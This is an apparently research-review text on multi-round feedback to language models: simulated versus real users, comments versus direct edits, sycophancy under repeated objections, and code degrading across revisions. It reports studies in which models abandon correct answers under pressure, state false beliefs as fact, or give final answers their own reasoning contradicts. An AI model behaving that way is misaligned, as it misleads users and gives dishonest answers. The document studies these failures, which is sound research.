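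Telling a model only that its answer is wrong can sometimes work as well as giving it written comments. In one test in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), the researchers told the model in each of 20 rounds that its answer was incorrect, even when it was right. Its best accuracy on GPQA was 80.3 percent, compared with 79.4 percent when another model wrote the feedback. This suggests that the feedback added little on this test beyond prompting the model to think again. However, both figures are from the best of the 20 rounds, so they don't show whether the feedback lowered accuracy in other rounds.

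The main contrary evidence comes from *RefineBench* (2025), which scored answers to 1,000 problems in 11 fields against checklists of what a good answer should contain. Most models improved greatly with checklist-based feedback, but gained little over five turns when they had to find the weaknesses themselves. Feedback may look so much more effective on RefineBench than on AIME because a missing checklist item can often simply be added, while a mistake in a maths problem may require the model to rework everything that follows.

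### What a teacher with the answer cannot show about people

Simulated people behave differently from real ones, at least as customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 participants with 31 simulators on tasks in which an AI agent handles customers' requests. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar, and they showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with real people, and the simulators rated the agents more favourably.

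The error can go in either direction. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

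These percentages don't carry over directly, because correcting a proof is a different job from returning a pair of shoes. But the teacher in the Feedback Friction experiment is idealised in some of the same ways. It can write a tenth comment as readily as the first, whereas the professional programmers who helped GPT-4 seem to have often given up after four or five turns. A plateau over ten rounds doesn't show how many rounds a person would be willing to try, or whether their comments would get worse as they became tired.

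It also never criticises a right answer, as people sometimes do, because the experimenters' software decides first which answers are wrong.

For these reasons, simulated teachers probably make feedback look more effective than it would be with ordinary users. But their results aren't a strict upper limit on what feedback can achieve, because the experiments rule out some things a person can do. A user who sees the same mistake a third time can write out the missing step, run the calculation elsewhere, or tell the model the answer and ask it to work out why. A person may also write better comments than a model, as programmers did for GPT-4's failed programs.

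## Why later rounds lose force: long conversations and direct edits

The ten-round plateau occurs partly because the easy errors disappear first. But the conversation also gets longer with every failed answer and comment. Several experiments have tested whether this history makes later comments less effective, and whether correcting the model's text directly works better. Most used simulated feedback over several rounds, and only two involved real people.

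A round of feedback can fail in three ways. Suppose the teacher in the pencil example comments that the office keeps 8 of the 48 pencils. The model might ignore the comment and answer 6 again. It might subtract the 8 but miscount the boxes, a step it had right before. Or it might correctly get 40 pencils and then divide them among 4 classes instead of 8. Choi, Lee and colleagues observed all three failures in *In-Place Feedback* (2025, revised 2026). They suspect that all three happen because the model rewrites its whole solution from the beginning after a comment, so any step can change.

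### Three measures on a logic puzzle

You can't tell from a final answer which of these failures occurred. Choi and colleagues therefore used logic-grid puzzles, where a program can check every cell. The clues describe a row of houses, and the model must work out who lives in each one, what they drink and so on. In this small invented example, the wrong cells are in bold.

| House | Solution | Before the comment | After the comment |
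|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice, tea, cat | **Eric**, tea, cat | Alice, tea, **dog** |
| 2 | Eric, milk, dog | **Alice**, **water**, dog | Eric, **water**, **cat** |
| 3 | Peter, water, fish | Peter, **milk**, fish | Peter, **milk**, fish |

The comment flags two cells. It tells the model that the person in house 2 is Eric, not Alice, and that the drink there is milk, not water. Three measures describe what the model did next:

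- Correct cells kept: five cells were right before the comment, and three of them (tea, Peter and fish) are still right, which makes 60 percent.
- Flagged cells corrected: the model replaced Alice with Eric but left the water, which makes 50 percent.
- Unflagged errors corrected: the comment didn't mention the wrong name in house 1 or the wrong drink in house 3. The model fixed the name but not the drink, which also makes 50 percent.

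Five cells were right before the comment and five were right after it, so accuracy alone would show no change. The first measure is 100 percent minus the spoil rate, applied to cells instead of whole answers. The other two split the fix rate into corrections given in the comment and corrections the model worked out itself.

### How the measures changed over nine rounds

Choi and colleagues gave 573 puzzles to three small open models: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model gave a first answer and then went through nine feedback rounds. In the main condition, a program chose up to four wrong cells that conflicted most with the clues and told the model their correct values.

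The models kept a larger share of their correct cells intact as the rounds went on. But from about the fifth round they corrected a steadily smaller share of the flagged cells, and after the first few rounds they rarely corrected errors that the comment hadn't mentioned.

Comparing the models with someone who only copies the corrections into the grid shows how much of the feedback the models ignored. The largest puzzles have 36 cells, and nine rounds of four corrections also make 36, so that person would solve every puzzle without understanding any clues. The table shows the models' results with ordinary comments and with edits that an automated editor made directly in the model's text.

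| Model | Cells right, comments | Cells right, edits | Puzzles solved, comments | Puzzles solved, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 95.9% | 97.2% | 77.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5% | 97.7% | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 88.3% | 65.2% | 79.0% |

A puzzle counts as unsolved if even one cell is wrong, so a small difference in the number of correct cells can become a large difference in the number of solved puzzles. With edits rather than comments, the models corrected more of the flagged cells in later rounds and more of the unflagged errors throughout, but they kept fewer correct cells in the early rounds. The editor left most of the surrounding text in place, including some errors that the comment hadn't flagged.

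Two larger models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, went through four rounds. They remained more responsive to flagged errors, and only Llama's responsiveness visibly declined. But both corrected fewer and fewer unflagged errors when they received comments.

### Does the old conversation get in the way?

The model corrects a smaller share of flagged cells in later rounds, possibly because the cells still wrong by round eight are the ones it was least likely to correct from the start. Choi and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of wrong cells left and the share of flagged cells corrected. That makes the number of remaining errors an unlikely cause, but those errors may still have been unusually hard to correct.

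They tested the effect of the earlier conversation by removing it, so that the model saw only the puzzle, its latest answer and the latest comment. The earlier conversation helped models keep what was already right but hindered new reasoning. This is better evidence than a plateau in accuracy that models become less responsive, because it comes from changing the conversation rather than from comparing early errors with late ones.

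Removing the history didn't raise accuracy to the level reached with edits. Choi and colleagues took this as evidence that opening a new chat, as people often recommend, isn't enough. But their shortened conversation still contained the latest wrong answer. A new chat in which the user describes the problem again wouldn't contain it, so the experiment didn't test the usual advice.

Another condition kept only the latest answer and at most the three most recent comments. On the maths and science tests described below, this shorter history gave lower final accuracy than the full conversation in seven of nine comparisons. Shortening the history is evidently not enough if it still contains the model's mistaken solution and the model rewrites all of it.

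### Editing the mistake instead of describing it

Choi and colleagues also compared comments with edits on ordinary questions: 500 hard competition maths problems, 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA. They removed the answer options so that the models couldn't succeed by elimination, which was possible in several earlier experiments.

GPT-5-mini, which had the correct answer, found the first serious mistake in each failed solution and explained how to fix it. In the comment condition, the model received this explanation as a new message. In the edit condition, GPT-5-mini also replaced the faulty sentence, the software deleted everything after it, and the model continued from the corrected sentence. A filter removed the final answer from both comments and edits.

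| Test | Model | First answer | After nine rounds of comments | After nine rounds of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | Gemma-3-4B | 49.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Competition maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| Competition maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% | 75.6% | 84.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-3-4B | 41.4% | 73.4% | 81.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% | 80.5% | 85.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2% | 75.1% | 84.8% |
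| GPQA | Gemma-3-4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3% | 46.0% | 69.0% |
| GPQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0% | 43.7% | 61.9% |

Edits did better in every row, by 5 to 10 points on the first two tests and by 18 to 26 on GPQA. These figures count a question as solved if the model answered it correctly in any round, so they don't show whether either method turned right answers into wrong ones.

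Edits kept their advantage over comments in the late rounds. After five rounds of comments, Qwen had 72 GPQA questions wrong, and four more rounds fixed 4 of them. After five rounds of edits, it had 53 wrong, and four more rounds fixed 14. In all nine rows of the table, the last four rounds of edits fixed a larger share of the remaining errors than the last four rounds of comments. The questions left in the edit condition were probably harder on average, since edits had already fixed more questions. Question difficulty alone therefore can't explain why later comments fixed so few errors.

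Unlike an ordinary comment, an edit pinpoints the passage that has to change and removes the mistake from the text. A third condition separates these effects by using localized comments, which pinpoint the passage but reach the model as a new message. With localized comments, Qwen reached 61 percent on GPQA, compared with 46 percent for ordinary comments and 69 percent for edits. About two thirds of the edits' advantage over ordinary comments came from saying exactly where the change belonged, which a user can do in any chat window. The remaining 8 points amount to about ten questions, so the estimated effect of removing the mistake is rough.

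### How much did the editor contribute?

A model that continues from a corrected sentence no longer has to work out that step. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 maths competition, Qwen, a small model, solved 1 at first, 3 after nine rounds of comments and 14 after nine rounds of edits. Tidier text is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement after edits, since GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model, had rewritten up to nine steps for Qwen.

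Another experiment supports this reading. Its feedback identified the mistake but didn't explain how to correct it. Edits still beat comments, but Qwen's final accuracy on GPQA was only 23 percent with edits and 16 percent with comments, compared with 69 and 46 percent with full corrections. Most of the gain therefore depended on the content of the correction rather than on whether it came as an edit or a comment. Editing is likely to help much less than the main results suggest when a person can tell that a step is wrong but can't supply the right one.

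Edits also had a smaller advantage over comments in larger models. After four rounds on GPQA, edits led comments by 11 to 24 points for the three small models, but by 2 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 7 for Gemma-3-27B. On the other question sets, the larger models gained 1 to 4 points from edits. Current models are far ahead of both and might gain even less, unless harder problems restore the difference.

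The automated editor often made poor edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, rated only 41 percent of its edits on the maths problems and 54 percent on the logic puzzles as appropriate. On maths, the editor often applied only part of the correction or deleted valid reasoning. On the puzzles, it commonly left text that depended on the mistake. It rarely rewrote more than the feedback called for. Choi and colleagues expect careful human editors to do better, which seems plausible for experts who know the right step, but their accuracy results include no human edits.

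### Fifteen experts refining summaries

A separate study by Choi and colleagues did involve people, though not on reasoning problems. They recruited 15 people who had each written at least one research paper in English. Participants chose papers they already knew well, and Gemma-3-27B summarised them. Each participant then refined the summary by sending comments, by editing the text, or by choosing between the two for each correction. They tried all three methods on the same material, in varying order, during a 90-minute session.

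After each method, they rated the final summary and their own fatigue on a scale from 1 to 10. On the same scale, they rated how well the model had followed their feedback, kept the parts they liked, and improved parts they hadn't mentioned. These last three ratings correspond to the three measures on the logic puzzles, but they are impressions instead of counts.

The participants preferred to mix comments and edits. That makes sense for a summary, where correcting a wrong number directly is easy but rewriting every sentence in a less technical style is tedious. Choi and colleagues measured only ratings, not whether the final summaries were more accurate. A participant who has just rewritten a sentence may like it better because it is their own.

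### When a task arrives in pieces

The harm done by a long conversation is clearer in a larger experiment that involved no corrections. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete tasks and had a simulated user reveal them one piece at a time. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that hasn't yet been given the melting rate may answer 3 hours. Once it has that rate, it must abandon its first answer to reach the correct one, 5 hours.

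The researchers ran each task ten times on each of 15 models. On average, performance was 39 percent lower when models received a task one piece at a time than when they received the complete task. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem. On the maths tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 91.7 percent with the original problem, 89.7 percent with all the pieces at once, and 70.7 percent with one piece at a time. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much overall as the others.

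The loss occurred even though the longer conversations had an advantage. The model could answer after every message, and only its best answer counted (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, conference version).

Lost ability explains only part of the decline. The models' score in good runs, measured at the 90th percentile, fell by 16 percent, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and keep relying on that solution after the user contradicted it.

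One comparison nearly isolates how much the old conversation lowers scores. After revealing all the pieces, the simulated user repeated them together in a final message. The table shows average scores over four of the tasks.

| Model | One piece at a time | Pieces repeated together at the end | All pieces in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

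In the last two columns, the model had all the information in a single message. It scored 14 to 18 points lower when that message followed an old conversation. Repeating all the information helped, but the earlier text still lowered the model's score considerably.

These numbers don't apply directly to comments on reasoning, because the user was adding missing facts, not pointing out mistakes. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models fail because they misunderstand what the user wants, not because they can't do the task. If so, performance should drop less when the user gives a precise correction on a fully stated problem than when the request emerges gradually. The tendency to stick with an earlier answer would still matter in both cases.

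### What newer models show

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39 to 33 percent. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks, which suggests developers have made more progress on code than on conversation in general.

Scores also fall later in a conversation in other tests, but these tests measure different things. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score for answers to patients' questions fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The later questions were follow-ups, not corrections, and may have been harder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 percent on opening requests and 68.6 percent on second follow-ups. Its score fell most at the first follow-up and then partly recovered, so the decline wasn't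 steady. The automated judge also lacked some of the earlier evidence, which may have lowered the later scores.

Newer models therefore still seem to do worse later in a conversation than at its start, though how much worse varies widely between tasks. None of these tests measures how well such models respond to a fifth comment on the same mistake.

### Starting afresh or editing the trace

Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when the old one is going badly. They suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then taking that summary to the new conversation. The user should check the summary first, because the model might list its own assumptions as the user's requirements. If the user has been correcting a solution, the summary should also include the facts established by earlier comments, such as the 8 pencils that belong to the office.

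A fresh start also discards the model's correct work, and the model may make new mistakes when redoing it. This matters little if the model misread the question and most of the solution is useless, but it matters more if a long derivation has one bad line near the end, because an edit would keep everything before the mistake.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, combine the two approaches. The user edits the reasoning trace like a document with tracked changes. The software highlights the edits, hides the numbers in the rest of the trace so that the model is less likely to repeat its old results, and removes most of the text after the correction. Another model then condenses the trace into a new prompt. The answering model receives this prompt and the original question, but not the old conversation.

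The researchers compared this with ordinary comments on 20,000 hard science and maths problems. A simulated user with access to the solutions wrote both the comments and the edits. The table shows the share of problems solved by the end of each round.

| Round | Comments | Edits in a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 65.2% | 74.9% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 81.5% |
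| 4 | 80.4% | 86.7% |

Edits led by 10 points after one round, but only by 3 after three rounds and 6 after four. The main benefit here was a more effective first correction, whereas in Choi and colleagues' experiment edits kept their advantage in late rounds. The comparison does little to isolate the effect of the old conversation, because the edited prompt differed from the comments in several other ways. On a set of exam questions, the correction rate fell by about 11 percent when the researchers replaced the edited responses with three rounds of conversation history. It fell by 18 percent when they left out only the condensing step and by 23 percent when they left out only the other text processing.

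To check the simulated user, Zhou and colleagues had university students edit the model's solutions to 200 difficult problems that it had initially got wrong. This is one of the few tests in which real people corrected written reasoning over several rounds. The model had solved 10 of the problems after one round, 58 after two, 112 after three and 172 after four. The share of remaining problems it solved in each round rose from 5 percent in the first to 68 percent in the fourth.

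This is weaker evidence for persistence than it appears. The simulated user's totals on the same problems were exactly 0, 50, 100 and 150, which suggests that the researchers selected the problems by the round in which the simulated user succeeded. If so, the low success in round one and the later rise would partly reflect that selection. The students could also write more of the solution into the trace each time. No group of students sent comments instead, so the test doesn't show that editing worked better for people.

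Other interfaces make the trace easier to read before anyone edits it. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes Hippo, a program that divides a long trace into short units and displays them as a tree. Users can add, change or delete a unit, explore a different branch, or pause the model while it is reasoning. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, this approach reached 96.1 percent accuracy by the fifth round and Deep Interaction reached 96.8 percent. The difference is small, so ease of use may matter more than how the software processes the edits.

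All these interfaces need a trace that the user can see and edit, which many commercial products don't provide. A user can still copy the correct part of the visible solution into a new conversation, add the corrected step and ask the model to continue from there. This keeps the useful work and leaves out the failed attempts. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a mistaken edit as closely as a correct one, so the user is responsible for getting the new step right.

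## Wrong and vague feedback: when a round makes answers worse

In most of the experiments described so far, the model received correct feedback, and only on wrong answers. People don't reliably do either. The graduate students who commented on GPT-4 Turbo's programs could look up solutions, yet 19 percent of the bugs they reported weren't real. A reader who doesn't know the answer will also criticise some answers that are right.

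This creates a dilemma. If a model accepts every comment, mistaken comments spoil its right answers. Researchers call this tendency to give way to the user *sycophancy*. If the model rejects every comment, it keeps its right answers but also its wrong ones. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) measures how well a model avoids both failures by its *selectivity*:

$$S = U - F_w$$

Here *U* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after a correct suggestion, and $F_w$ is the share of right answers that it abandons after a wrong suggestion. A model that accepts every suggestion scores 0, as does one that accepts none. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven assistants this way and found that models willing to change their answers couldn't necessarily tell good suggestions from bad ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that making models less willing to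 change their answers can also make them ignore good evidence.

No real person wrote the feedback in any of the studies below. Most used fixed phrases or messages from another model.

### A chemistry model that gives up right answers

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Resonance-8B, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. They tested it on 5,000 reactions and sent one scripted message after each answer, right or wrong. The message contained no chemistry, so it gave the model no good reason to change its answer.

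When told its answer was wrong, the model abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its right answers, depending on the stage of training, and corrected only about 6 percent of its wrong ones. The table gives the results for the fully trained model, which got 41.6 percent right at first. The last column applies the accuracy formula from the simple model of repeated rounds to the two rates.

| Message | Spoil rate | Fix rate | Accuracy after one round | Projected accuracy after ten rounds |
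|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 2.6% | 1.7% | 41.5% | 41% |
| Neutral request to review | 3.6% | 1.8% | 41.1% | 38% |
| Mild doubt | 11.7% | 3.9% | 39.0% | 28% |
| "Wrong" | 32.3% | 6.4% | 31.9% | 17% |
| None (a fresh attempt) | 25.1% | 17.4% | 41.3% | 41% |

If a user called every answer wrong, accuracy would fall to 32, 26 and 22 percent over three rounds and settle near 17 percent. Even a neutral request to review the answer would slowly lower accuracy. These projections assume the rates stay constant across rounds, but the experiment had only one round.

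A user who objected only to wrong answers would avoid the loss, but one such round would raise accuracy only from 42 to 45 percent. Discarding the same wrong answers and asking again from scratch would raise it to 52 percent, because the model fixed nearly three times as many errors on a fresh attempt as it did after being told "wrong." After an objection, the rejected answer was still in the prompt, which may have kept the model from starting over. A vote among nine separate attempts, without any feedback, reached 54 percent.

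Aneesh and colleagues found that telling the model it was wrong lowered its accuracy by 4.4 points after the first training stage and 9.7 after the last. They conclude that training made the model more sensitive to negative feedback, but the drop grew mainly because the better model had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. The spoil rate was almost the same at both stages, 31 and 32 percent, after a dip to 22 percent in between. Applying the first stage's rates to the last stage's starting accuracy gives a loss of 9.2 points, close to the 9.7 observed.

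### Repeating the same objection

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of sending models "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row, again regardless of whether the answer was right. The researchers then fitted the same accuracy formula to project long-run accuracy. On multiple-choice maths, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy under "You are wrong" started at 31.5 percent and was projected to fall to 21.8 percent. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst under "Are you sure?", with a projected fall from 41.4 to 25.8 percent.

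For "Think again", the formula predicted accuracy after nine rounds to within 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini. So constant rates are a reasonable approximation for empty objections, at least with these two small, old models.

The formula also explains an apparent exception. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10 percent accuracy and gained roughly 2 points with each of the three phrases. Random switching between options can produce such a gain when nearly every answer is wrong.

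### How long stronger models hold out

For *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues had a model play a user who is confidently mistaken and never gives in. It adapted each objection to the last reply, for up to 25 turns. One hundred questions contained false assumptions, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and another hundred contained stereotypes. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model being tested eventually stated the false belief as fact.

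| Model | False assumption, by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 62% |

The figures for false assumptions include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the model did not give the correct view at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, though a human annotator agreed with 88 percent of a sample of its verdicts.

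These totals can only rise, because each conversation ended as soon as the model gave in. This rule is the reverse of stopping at the correct answer, because every lapse counts and the model has no chance to recover.

A rising total also doesn't mean that each message becomes harder to resist. We can estimate from the table how likely a single message was to make a model give in, leaving out the conversations that started badly. From turns 2–5 to turns 6–10, this chance stayed at about 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 14 percent for DeepSeek, fell from 12 to 8 percent for Claude, and rose from 15 to 32 percent for Gemini. Only Gemini clearly became easier to sway. For the others, the total rose because more messages meant more chances to give in. Some increase in the effect of each message could still be hidden, since the conversations that last longest are probably those in which the model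 was firmest from the start.

DeepSeek gave in by turn 5 in 50 percent of conversations when the simulated user adapted its objections, but in only 20 percent when the user followed a fixed script. Tests with fixed phrases may therefore understate how often a persistent person can get a model to give in.

Models resist pressure better when they can check the facts themselves. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), frontier models with access to the original source material resisted four turns of pressure in 90 to 100 percent of trials, while a small 8-billion-parameter model resisted in at most 27 percent. A model may therefore be more likely to resist when a user mistakenly disputes a calculation than when the user disputes a fact about traffic lights, but no study here has tested 25 turns of objections to a written proof.

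### Reasons, bluntness and length

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models change their answers more often when an objection includes reasoning. On multiple-choice questions where two models disagreed, they presented one model's answer to the other as an objection. The challenged model's original answer was correct in roughly half the cases, and the objection was correct in the rest. The table shows averages across eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, after one round.

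| Form of the objection | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another answer, in a neutral tone | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15 points |
| The same, with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21 points |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22 points |
| "The answer should be C" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17 points |
| Both answers side by side in a new session | 31.1% | 55.7% | 25 points |

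Adding reasons to a neutral objection more than doubled its effect, but bluntly stating that the answer should be C, without reasons, made the models give way most often. The form of the objection changed how often they gave way far more than how well they told good objections from bad ones, which varied by only 10 points (last column). Models did best when they compared the two answers in a new session, where neither answer came from a user who disagreed with them.

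A longer argument isn't generally more persuasive. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options and showed the arguments to seven models that had answered correctly. On average, the models abandoned 48 percent of their right answers after a one-sentence argument and 50 percent after a ten-sentence one. The differences between models were much larger. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97 percent of its right answers, GPT-5.1 gave up 23 percent, and the steadiest, a mid-sized Qwen model, gave up 18 percent. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the models may keep more of their right answers in normal use.

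In Tang and colleagues' longer conversations, emotional appeals weakened the model's position 44 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for appeals to faulty logic and 22 percent for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotional appeals when a model was already wavering. Still, there is no evidence here that a user needs a good argument to make a model abandon a right answer.

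### "Try again" and other vague comments

A vague comment prompts the model to change something without specifying what. In an earlier result, Gemini 3 Flash benefited only a third as much from the single word "wrong" as from an explanation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found even less benefit on trivia questions, using scripted messages and mostly small open models. The message "I think that's wrong" made the models waver on right answers but rarely led them to correct wrong ones.

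Tran then followed 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Continuing to ask, up to the fifth turn, fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Telling the model the correct answer fixed 75 to 95 percent, depending on the wording. Across four models, giving a retrieved background sentence that didn't contain the answer fixed at most 16 percent of such persistent errors and made up to 70 percent of right answers wrong.

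Trivia is a hard case for vague comments because a model can't work out a fact it never learned. When the model can recalculate its answer, a vague comment may be enough. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, models with the original material corrected nearly all of their arithmetic errors when told only that "something is off", about as many as when the comment gave the exact location of the error. Models with only a lossy summary corrected almost nothing after the same comment. "Check your working" is therefore a reasonable comment only if the model has the information it needs, for example because all the figures are in the conversation.

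### Right reasoning, wrong answer

When challenged, a model sometimes changes its answer even though its reasoning trace still supports the original one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged open models eight times in a row with scripted messages. In one case, Qwen3-32B was asked where tonsil tissue is found. After a single "Are you sure?", it reasoned its way back to the correct option, C, and then answered D.

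With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B abandoned a right answer on 12 percent of general-knowledge questions, and in half of these cases its reasoning trace still reached the right answer. With the mode off, it abandoned a right answer on 30 percent, and its written reasoning was still right in only 13 percent of those cases. The reasoning was therefore right but the final answer wrong on about 6 percent of all questions with the mode on and 4 percent with it off, although the researchers say that reasoning creates this gap. The larger change was in cases where the reasoning itself went wrong, which fell from 26 percent of questions with the mode off to 6 percent with it on. On grade-school maths, the model abandoned a right answer on only 4 percent of problems with the mode on.

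Similarly, when the stronger models in the 25-turn conversations gave in, their visible reasoning still contained the correct position 50 to 87 percent of the time. In DeepSeek's trace from the traffic-light conversation, agreeing with the user was even described as a lie.

A reader who can see the trace should therefore check that the final answer follows from it. A mismatch is a reason to look again, but it doesn't prove the trace is right. When Li and colleagues automatically changed the answer to match the trace, accuracy fell on both multiple-choice tests, because after several challenges the trace also contained the wrong option the challenger had suggested.

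### Code that gets worse with each revision

A revision can also damage parts that nobody criticised. In the logic puzzles, for example, the models changed cells that were already correct. In a program, such damage can go unnoticed for many rounds because the code still runs.

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) tested ten rounds of scripted revision requests. Even when the requests were about security, only 27 percent of the rounds made the code safer overall, and most of those were among the first three. Later rounds introduced subtler weaknesses, so the code was less secure after ten rounds than at the start. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found a similar problem in 96 series of revisions by GPT-4o. With explicit instructions to improve security, the degradation rate was still 28.6 percent. Typically, the model removed input checks while improving something else.

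*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on programs that grew over three to eight rounds. The agents received new requirements instead of comments and had to extend their own earlier code. The share of redundant code rose in 75.5 percent of the projects, and the share of complexity in functions that were already complicated rose in 77 percent. Both shares rose less often, and by less, in the histories of 473 human-written projects. Instructions to write clean code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline.

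The agents began every round with a fresh conversation and saw only the existing code, so a long chat history can't have caused this decline. The pass rate on tests of core features also fell, from 65 to 36 percent, though later requirements may have been harder.

*Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested very small models that revised programs after seeing the results of running them. In one setup, three forced rounds of revision broke 6, 7 and 22 more programs than they fixed. When revision stopped as soon as a program worked, additional rounds kept raising the number of solved problems.

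### When to stop

The break-even condition for a batch of answers also works for a single one. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, another round raises that chance only when

$$p < \frac{c}{c+d}$$

For the chemistry model and the bare message "wrong", the threshold is 17 percent, so the message is worth sending only if the user is at least 83 percent sure that the answer is wrong. An objection that proposes another answer and gives full reasons requires much less certainty. At the rates that Kim and Khashabi measured, it helps overall if the user is right in more than about 41 percent of disagreements, assuming that either the user or the model is right. The two figures come from different models and tasks, but the gap is large. Someone who often uses the same model could estimate its rates by objecting to a few dozen answers that they have already checked.

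The threshold doesn't depend on how many rounds have passed. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that revise their own work, where each round uses about the same resources but improves the output less than the one before. Stopping once the output reached a certain quality worked better than stopping after a fixed number of rounds. This requires a usable measure of quality, which a person who doesn't know the answer often lacks.

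Such a person can still watch for signs that the rounds have stopped helping, including repetition. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), self-correcting agents had solved 62 percent of tasks after one attempt, 75 percent after three and 79 percent after five. After the third attempt, they mostly reused earlier plans with small changes.

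Another sign is that the user's next comment would only repeat the last one or express a general doubt. A few fresh attempts in new conversations are then a better use of the time. As with GPT-3, disagreement among them is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

Models abandon so many right answers after an objection that a changed answer is weak evidence that the objection was right. The user should look for a specific mistake that the new version points out and that they can check. If there is none, they can give both answers to the model in a new session and ask which is better, without saying which they prefer. They need to keep the earlier versions for this, because the latest one may not be the best.

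With code, the user can decide when to stop by checking whether the tests pass, but tests won't reveal a missing security check or a function that has become impossible to maintain. Someone still has to read every change, including changes to lines the user gave no feedback on.

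## Records of real use: conversations and case reports

In ordinary use, people decide for themselves when to give a model feedback and when to stop, whereas in an experiment the researchers decide. Conversation logs record real people, often over several exchanges, but much of their feedback concerns misread requests or missing files rather than the model's reasoning. In a few case reports from mathematics, real people do comment on a model's reasoning over several rounds, but each report covers only one or two problems.

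### How people respond when a conversation goes wrong

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on Anthropic's website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Anthropic drew the conversations at random from its free and paid chat plans and left out products such as Claude Code, where the model works as an agent.

To protect users' privacy, the Stanford researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, which Anthropic ran through Clio, a tool in which a language model answers questions about each conversation and groups similar answers into clusters. The researchers received a description of each cluster, its size, and the distribution of the other labels within it.

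Several of the questions were about *friction*, which the researchers defined as anything that slowed the user's progress, including misunderstandings, wrong outputs and failed attempts. If a conversation contained friction, the labelling model described what went wrong, its cause and how the user responded, and classified the outcome as productive, unproductive or mixed. The researchers then sorted the descriptions of users' responses by hand.

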